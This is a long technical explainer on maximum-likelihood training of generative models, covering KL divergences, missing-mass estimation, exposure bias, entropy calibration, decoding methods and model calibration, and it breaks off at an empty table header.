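# Maximum-likelihood training of text, audio, image and video models, and the distributions it produces

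## What maximum likelihood asks of a generative model

A generative model is a probability distribution over some kind of data, such as sentences, sound recordings, photographs or video clips, from which a computer can draw new samples. In current systems, a neural network defines the distribution, and the network's parameters, which number in the billions in large models, determine how probable each possible output is. Maximum likelihood is the usual way to set those parameters initially. An optimisation program adjusts them to make the training data as probable as possible under the model. Statisticians have fitted much smaller distributions this way for about a century.

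*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats the recorded examples as independent draws from an unknown data distribution. Training searches for parameters that bring the model's distribution close to the data distribution, and the trained model then stands in for it as a source of new examples. Maximum likelihood corresponds to one definition of "close".

### The loss and its floor

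Suppose a clerk records coin tosses. Of the entries, 49.95% read "heads", 49.95% read "tails", and 0.1% read "haeds", a misspelling. A model of these records gives each of the three strings a probability.

The log-likelihood of an entry is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The natural logarithm yields a number in nats and the base-2 logarithm a number in bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The cross-entropy loss is the average negative log-likelihood of real data under the model, so minimising this loss is the same thing as maximising likelihood. Write p for the data distribution and q for the model's. The loss then splits into two parts:

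```
cross-entropy = − Σ p(x) log q(x)
              = − Σ p(x) log p(x)  +  Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]
              =   entropy of the data  +  KL(data || model)
```

The sums run over every possible piece of data x, and the second line adds and subtracts log p(x). The entropy measures how unpredictable the data are and does not depend on the model. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from data to model, or forward KL, which is the negative of the sum of p(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)]. Since ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, that sum is at most the sum of q(x) − p(x), which is at most zero. The forward KL is therefore never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical.

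For the clerk's records the entropy is 0.700 nats, or 1.01 bits, nearly all of it from the toss itself. No model can have a lower expected loss on new entries. (With continuous data a probability density takes the place of the probability. Densities can exceed 1, so the loss can then be negative, but the split holds all the same.)

With enough data and enough capacity, meaning a network flexible enough to express the right distribution, the loss is therefore lowest when the model matches the data distribution, including its errors, because the objective does not distinguish a mistake in the records from a rare but correct entry. A perfect model of the clerk writes "haeds" once in a thousand entries. A model that made the misprint one-tenth as often as the clerk, and split the remaining probability equally between the two correct words, would have a loss about 0.0014 nats higher. A model that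 gave the misprint zero probability would have an infinite loss, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a large text corpus inevitably contains errors and half-truths. They also note that a language model would need a prohibitive amount of data to match its training distribution exactly, so in practice training moves a model toward that optimum without reaching it.

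The optimal model under maximum likelihood does not produce behaviour that is absent from the training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves this for a model made of several overlapping bell curves. If the training data come from only some of the curves, the forward-KL minimum gives the others a weight of exactly zero, even if the model produced them before. The proof covers only a simple mixture at its optimum, and a neural network that stops training well short of the optimum may keep some of the behaviour missing from the data.

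### Why the objective fits every kind of data

Lai and colleagues point out that the loss can be computed without evaluating the unknown data distribution. One averages −log q(x) over the recorded examples and leaves out the data's entropy, which is a constant. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) states more generally that forward KL is usable whenever one can sample the target, while reverse KL requires evaluating the target's probability at a given point. Forward KL therefore works for photographs, which are easy to collect even though nobody can compute their true probabilities. The procedure also doesn't require anyone to judge which photographs are good.

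The same loss applies to images, video, audio and text once they are represented as arrays or sequences. Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative models, writes an image as a height-by-width array with three colour values per pixel, a video as a stack of such arrays, and a sound recording as a list of measurements for each audio channel. Text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list.

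Every record also produces a nonzero gradient unless the model already gave it a probability of 1. Suppose the network outputs one score for each possible item, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) shows that the gradient of forward KL with respect to the scores is then the model's probabilities minus the data's. For a single record, the data's probability is 1 for the recorded item and 0 for everything else. If a model gives "heads", "tails" and "haeds" the probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and the next record reads "tails", the gradient is 0.4, −0.6 and 0.2. A gradient descent step therefore raises the score of "tails" and lowers the other two. Averaged over many records, these steps pull the model's frequencies towards those of the data.

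Finally, researchers can use the loss to compare models. They hold out some of the data, train on the rest and compute the loss on the held-out part, where memorising the training examples brings no advantage. The entropy of the data is the same for any two models, so the difference between their expected held-out losses is exactly the difference between their forward KLs. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* warns that being able to optimise forward KL does not imply being able to evaluate it. Each model's forward KL remains unknown because calculating it requires the entropy of the data, which is also unknown. A held-out loss of 2.0 nats could therefore mean a poor model of predictable data or a nearly perfect model of unpredictable data. The loss is also an average over all the held-out data, so a fall does not show which part the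 model now fits better.

### Getting a probability out of a network

All this assumes that one can compute q(x), which is hard. A network can easily assign a positive score to any image, but turning scores into probabilities requires dividing by the total score of all possible images. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, each typically with 256 possible values, so the total has 256 to the power 196,608 terms. Lai and colleagues treat the difficulty of computing this sum, the normalising constant, as what drove the development of the different families of generative model.

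Designers have three main ways to deal with the difficulty of computing the likelihood. They can split the data into small parts and predict them one after another, using the chain rule of probability. They can build the network as an invertible transformation of simple random noise and apply the change-of-variables formula, which also gives an exact likelihood. Or they can maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood. Diffusion models, the basis of many image generators, use this third approach. Generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, do not use a likelihood and instead train against a second network, which is trained to distinguish their samples from real data. Lai and colleagues call this training notoriously unstable.

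The chain rule reads:

```
q(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · q(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)
```

Each factor is the probability of one part given all the parts before it. This factorisation is exact for every distribution, and it replaces the impossible sum with many small ones. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens normalises over 100,000 options at each position, whatever the length of the text.

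Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If a model gives the three tokens of a short sentence the probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the sentence has probability 0.04, and its log-likelihood is −0.69 − 2.30 − 0.22 = −3.22 nats (with rounding). The second token contributes most of the loss and most of the gradient. A page of a thousand tokens thus contains a thousand prediction problems, and the optimiser can work on them all at once because the whole page is already available. Sampling is slower because the model must draw each token before it can compute the distribution of the next. Lai and colleagues name this slowness as the main drawback of the approach.

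### When the model cannot match the data

The KL divergence is not symmetric. The reverse KL, KL(model || data), averages log [q(x)/p(x)] over the model's own samples instead of log [p(x)/q(x)] over real data. Both divergences are zero when the distributions are equal, but otherwise they can rank models in opposite orders.

Suppose we can choose between only two models of the clerk's records. Model A spreads its probability too widely and produces the misprint in a fifth of its samples. Model B produces "heads" nearly every time. Cross-entropies and divergences are in nats.

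| | "heads" | "tails" | "haeds" | Cross-entropy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0.700 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.917 | 0.217 | 0.882 |
| Model B | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 3.458 | 2.758 | 0.685 |

A is much the better model by forward KL, and so by likelihood, but B is better by reverse KL. Forward KL weights each item by its frequency in the data. "Tails" makes up about half of the records and B gives it a probability of 0.001, so this word adds 0.4995 × ln 499.5, or about 3.10 nats, to B's total. A's many misprints have little direct effect because misprints are rare in the records. A's loss comes from giving the two correct words too little probability. Reverse KL weights each item by its frequency in the model's output. A produces the misprint at 200 times its true rate, which adds 0.2 × ln 200, or about 1.06 nats,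 to A's total. B rarely produces "tails", but this contributes almost nothing to its total.

A's behaviour is called mode covering. (A mode is a region where probability concentrates, here one of the two correct words.) A limited model that minimises forward KL puts some probability everywhere the data lie, but it also puts probability where there are no data, which leads to bad samples. *Surprisal-Rényi Free Energy* (2026) describes outputs that have a high likelihood under the model but look unrealistic by the standard of the data. B's behaviour is called mode seeking.

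*TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models for diversity, traces the asymmetry to zeros. Where real data exist and the model's probability goes to zero, the forward penalty grows without limit, while in the reverse direction an item with zero model probability adds exactly zero. Collapsing onto a single mode still carries a finite reverse penalty, so *TMPO* slightly overstates the case in concluding that a model can do this without penalty. *CoDMD* (2026) calculates that, when data fall into separate components, a model that reproduces one component perfectly and ignores the rest has a reverse KL of −log(weight), where the weight is that component's share of the data. The best choice under that restriction is the heaviest component. A model that wrote only "heads" would drop about half of the data, yet its reverse KL would be a modest −ln 0.4995, or 0.694 nats, close to B's 0.685,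 while its forward KL would be infinite.

The gradients differ even more than the totals. For B, the forward-KL gradient on the score of "tails" is 0.001 − 0.4995, or about −0.5. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* gives a formula for the reverse-KL gradient, which has an extra factor of the model's own probability and is about −0.007 here. Descending either gradient raises the score, as it should, but the reverse-KL gradient is about seventy times smaller, so a model trained with it recovers a lost mode slowly.

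This contrast depends on how few models are on the list. If a third model had the data's own probabilities, both divergences would select it. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress that the contrast between covering and seeking holds when the family of available distributions is too restricted to reach a divergence of zero, and that a flexible family can approximate a complicated target well under either divergence. Papers often omit this condition. In *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, for instance, Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026) introduce supervised fine-tuning (further likelihood training on chosen examples) as a mode-covering forward-KL objective and reinforcement learning as a mode-seeking reverse-KL one, as if the direction of the divergence alone determined whether a model covers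 or seeks modes.

Whether a large neural network counts as restricted is less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues place large pretrained models on the flexible side, but capacity is only one limit. Kalai and colleagues point to another, the data requirement. In practice, some forward KL always remains. Pinsker's inequality, which *TMPO* uses, gives a rough bound on its effect. No item's probability can differ between data and model by more than √(KL/2), with KL in nats, so at a forward KL of 0.0002 the gap is at most one percentage point. A gap of that size would be negligible for "tails" but would allow an elevenfold increase for the misprint. The inequality holds for both directions of KL, because the gap between two probabilities is the same whichever distribution comes first. *TMPO* nevertheless presents the bound as a guarantee of diversity that reward maximisation, which it equates with reverse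 KL, cannot offer. The choice of direction matters most when the divergence stays well above zero.

### Probability for things not yet seen

Matching the data distribution also means giving the right amount of probability to items that are not in the training set. The training loss cannot determine that amount, because a network with unlimited capacity minimizes it by reproducing the training records in their observed proportions. Kalai and colleagues point out that such a model makes no errors if its records contain none, but fails to estimate the distribution. It gives every new item zero probability, so its held-out loss is infinite if the held-out data contains even one new item.

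The missing mass is the total probability of everything absent from a sample. I. J. Good published an estimate of it in 1953 that grew out of his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes this Good–Turing estimate as the fraction of the sample that consists of items seen exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 samples are items that occurred once, about 20% of future samples will be new.

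Any of the 1,000 samples was equally likely to arrive last. The last arrival was new if the other 999 contain no copy of it, which is true of 200 samples. The chance that it was new is therefore 200 in 1,000, and the next arrival should have nearly the same chance of being new. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) illustrates the missing mass with an alphabet of four letters, a to d, and the sample b, c, b. The missing mass is the probability of a plus that of d, since neither appears in the sample. Only c occurs once among the three draws, so the estimate is one third.

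Three samples are too few to trust, but the estimate improves quickly with more. Its bias is at most 1/n for n samples, or 0.1 percentage points in the example with 1,000. Random error is larger. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, proves that the mean squared error is about 0.608/n for the least favourable distribution, so the typical error with 1,000 samples is at most 2.5 percentage points. Other methods could not do far better in the worst case, since Rajaraman and colleagues show that every estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at least about 0.25/n, which corresponds to a typical error of 1.6 points with 1,000 samples.

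Those errors are absolute, so if the true missing mass is 0.1%, an error of one percentage point is ten times as large as the quantity being estimated. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator is reliable in relative terms for every distribution. The calculation also assumes independent samples, and web pages that copy one another are not independent.

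The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of unseen items, depends on what counts as an item. Among whole photographs or whole pages of text, almost every item occurs once if exact copies are set aside, so the estimate is close to 100%. A model can't do well on such data by counting and replaying training examples; what it learns from some examples has to carry over to others. Among single common words, the missing mass is tiny. In both cases, the estimate gives only the total probability of the unseen items and doesn't identify them.

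### Likelihood and reward

Likelihood training averages the model's log-probability over real data. A reward objective, which developers commonly apply afterwards, averages a score over the model's own samples. GX-Chen and colleagues write it as the expected reward of the model's outputs, usually with a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. This objective doesn't need recorded answers, but a person, a program or another network must score the samples. If every correctly spelled entry in the clerk's book scores 1 and every misprint 0, model A averages 0.8 and model B 0.999, so the reward ranks B higher while likelihood ranks A higher. An exact copy of the data distribution also averages 0.999, and a model that writes only "heads" scores a perfect 1, though its cross-entropy on the clerk's records is infinite. Likelihood training can correct a model that almost never writes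 "tails", because a single record of the word produces a large gradient, whereas a reward can only act on "tails" once the model has produced it.

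## Text: next-token prediction and long generations

Developers fit a language model to recorded text one token at a time, then use it to write new text. The network reads different context in the two cases.

### One training step

A tokeniser, a fixed program that splits text into vocabulary entries, turns the sentence "The cat sat on the mat." into a list of perhaps seven whole numbers. The network processes the whole list at once, but the calculation at each position can use only that position and the ones before it. At every position, a softmax over the vocabulary gives the probabilities of the next token. After "The cat sat", it gives probabilities for "on", "down" and some 100,000 other tokens. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability of "on", because "on" comes next in the text. The training program averages the losses over all positions in this and many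 other texts, then takes a gradient step to lower the average.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, write the whole procedure as one maximisation over the available models q:

```
maximise  Σ over texts  Σ over positions t   log q( yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ )
```

The inner sum is the log-likelihood of an entire text, so training on single tokens is exact maximum likelihood for whole texts.

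During training, the tokens the model conditions on always come from the recorded text. Suppose that after "The cat sat" the model gives "on" a probability of 0.02 and strongly favours "down". The loss at that position is large, but the context for the next prediction is still "The cat sat on". This method, called teacher forcing, never conditions the model on its own predictions.

### When the model reads its own text

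To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the context and runs the network again. If the token is slightly odd, the model's next prediction is based on a passage that no person wrote. The model had little training on such passages, so its next distribution is likely to be worse, making another odd token more probable. Researchers call this exposure bias or error accumulation.

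*DistillLens* (2026) gives a formula for the excess error that accumulates when a model reads its own output instead of perfect context. Let ε be the average divergence per token when the model reads perfect context, and R the total divergence over l tokens when it reads its own output. The excess error is (R − lε)/(lε). If ε is 0.1 nats and l is 100, then lε is 10 nats, and an R of 15 nats would mean an excess of 50%. The formula requires a reference distribution that can be evaluated, so it suits small models trained to imitate a larger one. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a model trained this way that handles both images and text. On 1,000 held-out responses of more than 100 tokens, the gap between the two accumulated errors widened with length.

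Researchers have tried to close the gap during training. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) lists several attempts from 2015 and 2016, including scheduled sampling, which gradually replaces real tokens in the training context with the model's own. It also cites a 2019 analysis in which Schmidt questioned how large the effect is in open-ended writing.

If the set of available models contains the true distribution, the model with the highest likelihood is close to the true distribution over whole texts, and this guarantee does not depend on how long the texts are. Rohatgi and colleagues state it in squared Hellinger distance, which measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 2. With a million candidate models and 100,000 training texts, the distance is below 0.0004 with 99% confidence, whether each text has ten tokens or ten thousand. This result qualifies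 the speculation by some researchers, including Yann LeCun, that error accumulation is a fundamental limit of next-token prediction.

The guarantee fails when the set of models does not contain the true distribution, the same condition that made the difference between covering and seeking modes matter. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which the set contains a model at squared distance ε² from the true distribution, yet likelihood training selects one whose squared distance grows in proportion to ε² times the sequence length. They also prove that any objective that adds up token-by-token losses has this weakness in the worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) suggests that the accumulation seen in practice may come from the architecture, the data or the optimisation, and not necessarily from the objective. Since nobody can check whether a transformer can represent the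 true distribution of English, the size of the effect has to be measured.

### Entropy calibration

Human text has no computable reference distribution, so researchers need another measure of drift. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, proposed comparing two averages of the same quantity:

```
entropy on own text   =  average of −log q(y) over texts y that the model writes
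loss on human text    =  average of −log q(y) over texts y that people wrote
```

A model is entropy calibrated if its entropy equals its loss. A perfect model is calibrated because both equal the entropy of the data. The limited models of the clerk's coin records are miscalibrated in opposite directions. Model A, which spread its probability too widely, has an entropy of 1.055 nats, above its loss of 0.917. Model B, which wrote "heads" nearly every time, has an entropy of 0.016, below its loss of 3.458. A calibrated model can still be poor. Braverman and colleagues note that a model that ignores context and draws each word by its overall frequency shows no drift.

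"Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models" tested four models of the time and found too much entropy in the long generations of all four. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. The corresponding figure for GPT-2's own long generations was 61.2, a rise of about 0.95 nats per token.

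A small forward KL per token does not rule out large drift over a long generation. A forward KL of ε nats per token adds up to εt over t tokens, and Pinsker's inequality then allows averages under the model and the data to differ by an amount proportional to √(εt). *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) gives the worst-case deviation between entropy and loss at step t as ε + √(εt), leaving out constants. With ε at 0.001 nats, that is 0.10 nats at the tenth token and 1.0 at the thousandth. The exact bound, from Braverman and colleagues, also contains the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, it comes to about 15 nats per token, which exceeds the maximum possible entropy of 10.8 nats, so the bound does not predict how much drift will occur.

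Cao and colleagues measured it in nineteen base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles (the WikiText-103 dataset), stories from an online writing forum (WritingPrompts) and solutions to programming problems (CodeContests). Each dataset supplied 5,000 examples. The models received 128 tokens of the human-written text and wrote up to 1,024 more. For stories and code, the prompt or problem came before the human-written text.

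On human text, the loss per token stayed level or fell slightly over the course of a passage, but on the models' own text, the entropy per token rose with length in all four families. The human-text result agrees with *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner et al., 2025), which found that well-trained models predict real text better as the context grows beyond 1,000 tokens, in some cases with no sign of a plateau.

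In samples from Qwen2.5-14B, passages with very low entropy were repetitive or copied from the training data, such as a numbered list of tropical storms or a near-verbatim encyclopedia entry on an episode of *The Office*. Passages around 2.5 nats per token read like ordinary articles, though they weren't always accurate. At 5 nats the sentences were incoherent, and one excerpt at 7.6 nats was a string of code fragments and stray symbols. MAUVE, an automatic score that compares generated text with human text, also dropped at very low and very high entropy.

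### Slow improvement with size

Larger models have a lower loss, but they do not always drift less. Cao and colleagues defined calibration error as average entropy per token minus average loss, and fitted straight lines to its logarithm against the logarithm of the parameter count. The slope, or scaling exponent, was about 0.0 on both kinds of prose and −0.2 on code for the two older families, Llama 2 and Pythia. For Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, it was about −0.13 on prose and −0.35 on code.

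An exponent of −0.10 means that the error is proportional to size to the power −0.10. A tenfold increase in size therefore removes only about a fifth of the error, and dividing the error by 10 requires multiplying the size by 10 to the power 1/0.10, or 10¹⁰. For the newer families, that factor is about 50 million on prose, where the exponent is −0.13, and about 700 on code. Cao and colleagues varied the parameter count but express the factor of 10¹⁰ as an increase in training data, which assumes that data and parameters grow in proportion. They speculate that the newer families do better because developers now finish pretraining on cleaner and less varied text, but only Pythia's developers have published their training details, so nobody outside the companies can test this explanation.

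Cao and colleagues base their explanation for the slow improvement on word frequencies. In human text, the i-th most common word has a probability roughly proportional to 1/i^α, with α close to 1, which is a power law with a long tail of rare words. They imagine a simple model that memorises the counts of m training tokens and draws new tokens in proportion to those counts. The model behaves normally until it draws a token that it saw only once in training. It then "derails" and samples all later tokens from a higher-entropy distribution.

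If the chance of derailing is q per token and q is small, about a fraction qt of generations have derailed by step t. Average entropy therefore rises in a straight line with length, at a slope proportional to q. The chance q is the share of the training sample that consists of items seen once, the same fraction that the Good–Turing estimate uses. For a power law with an unlimited vocabulary its expected value is

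```
q  ≈  C · m^(1/α − 1)
```

where C depends only on α. More data makes the known rare words less rare, but it also brings in new words seen only once. At α = 1.5 the exponent is −0.33, so ten times the data cuts q by a little more than half. At α = 1.1 the exponent is −0.09 and the same increase cuts q by about 19%.

The measured α is 1.5 for the code dataset and 1.114 for the stories, which gives predictions of −0.33 and −0.10, close to the fitted values for the newer families. For Wikipedia, α is 0.918 and the formula gives +0.089, which would mean that error grows with data. This prediction deserves less weight because the derivation requires α to be above 1. Otherwise, the probabilities in an unlimited vocabulary can't sum to one.

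Two other steps in the argument are weak. A modern model trains on trillions of tokens and has seen almost every vocabulary entry many times, so the rare items would have to be facts, names or ideas, which Cao and colleagues assume follow a similar power law. They also acknowledge that three datasets are few for a relationship between two exponents. The finding that size helps little with prose doesn't depend on this explanation, though it covers only models released by 2024.

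### Temperature, top-k and top-p

A softmax gives every token a probability above zero. If the 99,000 unsuitable tokens at each step share 1% of the probability, a program that samples from this distribution will draw one every hundred tokens on average, and its chance of writing 1,000 tokens without one is about 1 in 23,000. Users rarely see the derailed text that results because few systems sample from the learned distribution unchanged.

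The opposite policy, always taking the most probable token, also departs from the distribution. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most probable sequence of 20 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only 0.08%, while over half of all sets of 20 tosses contain 13 to 15 heads. Text generated by always taking the most probable token is similarly atypical, and it tends to be generic and repetitive.

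Common sampling methods lie in between. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so a T below 1 favours likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set shrinks when a few tokens hold most of the probability. The table shows each method applied to a vocabulary of four tokens.

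| | Learned | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.50 | 0.685 | 0.625 | 0.526 |
| Second token | 0.30 | 0.247 | 0.375 | 0.316 |
| Third token | 0.15 | 0.062 | 0 | 0.158 |
| Fourth token | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.142 | 0.810 | 0.662 | 0.993 |
| Loss if the learned probabilities are correct | 1.142 | 1.276 | infinite | infinite |

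All three lower the entropy and raise the loss on human documents. Cao and colleagues use this loss to measure diversity, because a model can only have a low loss if it covers what people write. By that measure, the methods improve quality but reduce diversity. When they lowered the temperature from 1.0 towards 0.8, entropy fell and loss rose in every model family they tested. The temperature at which entropy and loss matched was similar for small and large models, which may be why developers apply about the same truncation to both.

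Lowering the temperature and using top-p sampling can improve quality substantially. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) had models reason in writing before answering science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The base model Llama-3-70B scored 78.0% at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, but 63.5% when sampled from its unaltered distribution. With the same change, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 54% to 37%, while the instruction-tuned 70B model's fell by less than 3 points.

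Applying a temperature to each token is not the same as applying it to whole texts, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows that lowering the per-token temperature can even raise the entropy of the whole text. Suppose the first of two tokens is A with probability 0.51 and B with probability 0.49. After A, the second token has two options with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, and after B, one option has probability 0.99. Lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 makes A more likely, and the token after A is less predictable than the token after B, so the entropy of the pair rises from 1.053 to 1.077 nats.

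### An apparent contradiction

Yang and colleagues (TMLR, 2026, according to *Beyond Surface Alignment*, 2026) report that entropy usually falls as generation proceeds, in both base and tuned models. They express it as a branching factor, the exponential of the entropy per token. This seems to conflict with the finding of Cao and colleagues, but the two results may be compatible because the sampling methods differed. Yang and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.9 and computed the entropy of the truncated distribution, whereas Cao and colleagues sampled from the full one. Truncation removes the rare tokens that are supposed to cause derailment, and a model conditioned only on likely tokens may well settle into a narrower range. A direct test would have to run both settings on the same models and prompts.

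In one experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's context with random tokens and let it continue. The branching factor jumped, as the derailment explanation predicts, and then declined again. Real models seem to recover at least partly when truncation keeps out further rare tokens, whereas a derailed text never recovers in the simple model of Cao and colleagues.

### Instruction tuning

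Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, acts much like lowering the temperature. In Qwen2.5 and Llama 2, Cao and colleagues found that it reduced entropy and increased the loss on human text. The effect was stronger in larger Qwen2.5 models, and the largest ended up with too little entropy. This helps explain how assistants write long, coherent answers even though their base models drift. Some of the added loss may arise because developers don't tune assistants to continue encyclopedia articles.

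Llama 3 was an exception, as its calibration error seemed to increase after tuning. Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in the tokeniser configuration, so this result is hard to interpret.

### Calibration without the cost

Every remedy so far raises the loss, but calibration does not require this in principle. Braverman and colleagues proved that a temperature applied to whole texts can match entropy to loss without making the loss worse. The method raises the probability of each complete text to a power, chosen to minimise the loss on human text. The derivative of the loss is the difference between the average log-probability of human texts and that of the model's own texts. At the minimum this derivative is zero, so the two averages are equal and entropy matches loss. The loss cannot rise, because the options include a power of 1, which leaves the model unchanged. However, rescaling the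 new probabilities so that they sum to 1 requires a sum over all possible texts, which is the normalising constant that the chain rule was meant to avoid.

Cao and colleagues replace that sum with a prediction. For each candidate token v they adjust the log-probability using the future entropy, which is the model's total uncertainty about the rest of the text if v comes next:

```
new score of v  =  (1 + α) · log q(v | context)  −  α · (future entropy after v)
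```

Here α is a fitted weight, unrelated to the power-law exponent. When α is positive, the adjustment penalises tokens that lead to derailed text. It penalises an unusual word less if the word leads to sensible text, whereas top-k would exclude that word.

The procedure works backwards from the last token. It fits the weight for the final step, trains predictors of the entropy that remains after each candidate token, uses them to fit the weight one step earlier, and repeats this until it reaches the first token. The proof assumes that an efficient learning algorithm can predict future entropy with a small average error on new text. Under this assumption, the resulting model has a small gap between entropy and loss, and its loss is no higher than the original model's.

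Cao and colleagues call the procedure impractical. It needs a separate predictor for each combination of position and vocabulary entry, which comes to about 100 million for 1,024 positions and 100,000 tokens, and each predictor needs training data from repeated sampling. The proof therefore shows that the trade-off between stability and diversity is avoidable in principle, if future entropy is learnable.

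Shorter lookaheads take less computation. Braverman and colleagues had already tried a one-step version on an LSTM, an older type of network, and cut the perplexity of its generations by about 20 points. Ahmed and Singh look four tokens ahead, but estimate future entropy only for tokens that the random draw could still select. They calculate that there are about four of these per step. In their measurements, the entropy of the resulting text closely followed the target, while top-k, top-p and min-p (which drops tokens far less probable than the leading one) remained miscalibrated even after tuning. GPT-5, as judge, preferred their stories to those from min-p 58% of the time, against 54% for top-k.

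Their formal guarantee is narrower than the one Cao and colleagues prove. It covers single steps taken from real contexts, but not steps where the model continues from its own output. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their method scored 85.4% and the best alternative 79.3%. All the accuracies they report are multiples of 1/82, which suggests that they tested on 82 problems and that the difference was five correct answers.

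## Text: calibration and invented facts

Entropy calibration compares two averages over long texts, but calibration more commonly refers to individual predictions. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain. This is a modest standard, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average every day also meets it. A language model's predictions are the probabilities it assigns to its answers, and maximum-likelihood training tends to calibrate them even though the loss has no term for calibration.

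### Why minimising cross-entropy calibrates a model

Kalai and colleagues explain this with a small change to a trained model. Take every output whose probability under the model q exceeds some threshold, multiply those probabilities by a factor s, and rescale the whole distribution so that it sums to 1 again. Real examples above the threshold gain ln s in log-likelihood, while all examples lose the logarithm of the new total. At s = 1, which leaves the model unchanged, the slope of the loss is

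```
slope at s = 1   =   q(above) − p(above)
```

where q(above) is the total probability that the model gives to outputs above the threshold, and p(above) is the share of real data among those outputs.

Suppose the model gives 60% of its probability to outputs above the threshold, but 70% of the data lies there. The slope of the loss is −0.1, so scaling up the probabilities of these outputs lowers the loss. The best factor is about 1.56, which raises the model's share to 70% and saves 0.022 nats. At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero and the two shares are equal, so training has not finished. The remaining gap, δ = |q(above) − p(above)|, measures miscalibration at that threshold. Anyone with access to the model and its training data can estimate δ by comparing the fraction of training examples above the threshold with the fraction of the model's samples above it.

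The argument requires only that the network can approximate this rescaling and that training finds such easy improvements. The model does not have to match the data distribution. The argument applies only to text like the training data.

A fact can be worded in many ways ("Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital of France is Paris"), so calibrated token probabilities do not guarantee calibrated answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. They drew many samples per question, used another language model to reduce each to a short answer, and took the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned in writing first. Instruction-tuned models were not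 reliably calibrated.

Their explanation extends the rescaling argument. If a model is 70% confident on questions that it answers correctly only 60% of the time, lowering the probability of every wording of its most likely answer would reduce the loss. To make that correction, the network must adjust the probabilities of its first token, so it needs an internal estimate of what its answer will be. Such an estimate is plausible for a one-word reply, but much less so when the answer depends on several paragraphs of reasoning that the model has yet to generate. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would reduce the loss. They assume that pretraining finds all the easy corrections, and support this with partial proofs and the experiments.

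### Measurements before and after post-training

The best-known evidence is a pair of histograms from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The histograms compare the probabilities the model gave to options A to D on multiple-choice questions with how often those options were correct. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but the calibration error was clearly larger after reinforcement learning. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* interprets the increase as a result of reducing invented facts, though it notes that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from calibration of freely generated text.

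Newer open models show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the expected calibration error of six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU. This error, where zero is perfect, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bins of predictions grouped by confidence, weighted by bin size.

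| | Error: base | Error: tuned, plain prompt | Error: tuned, chat format | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
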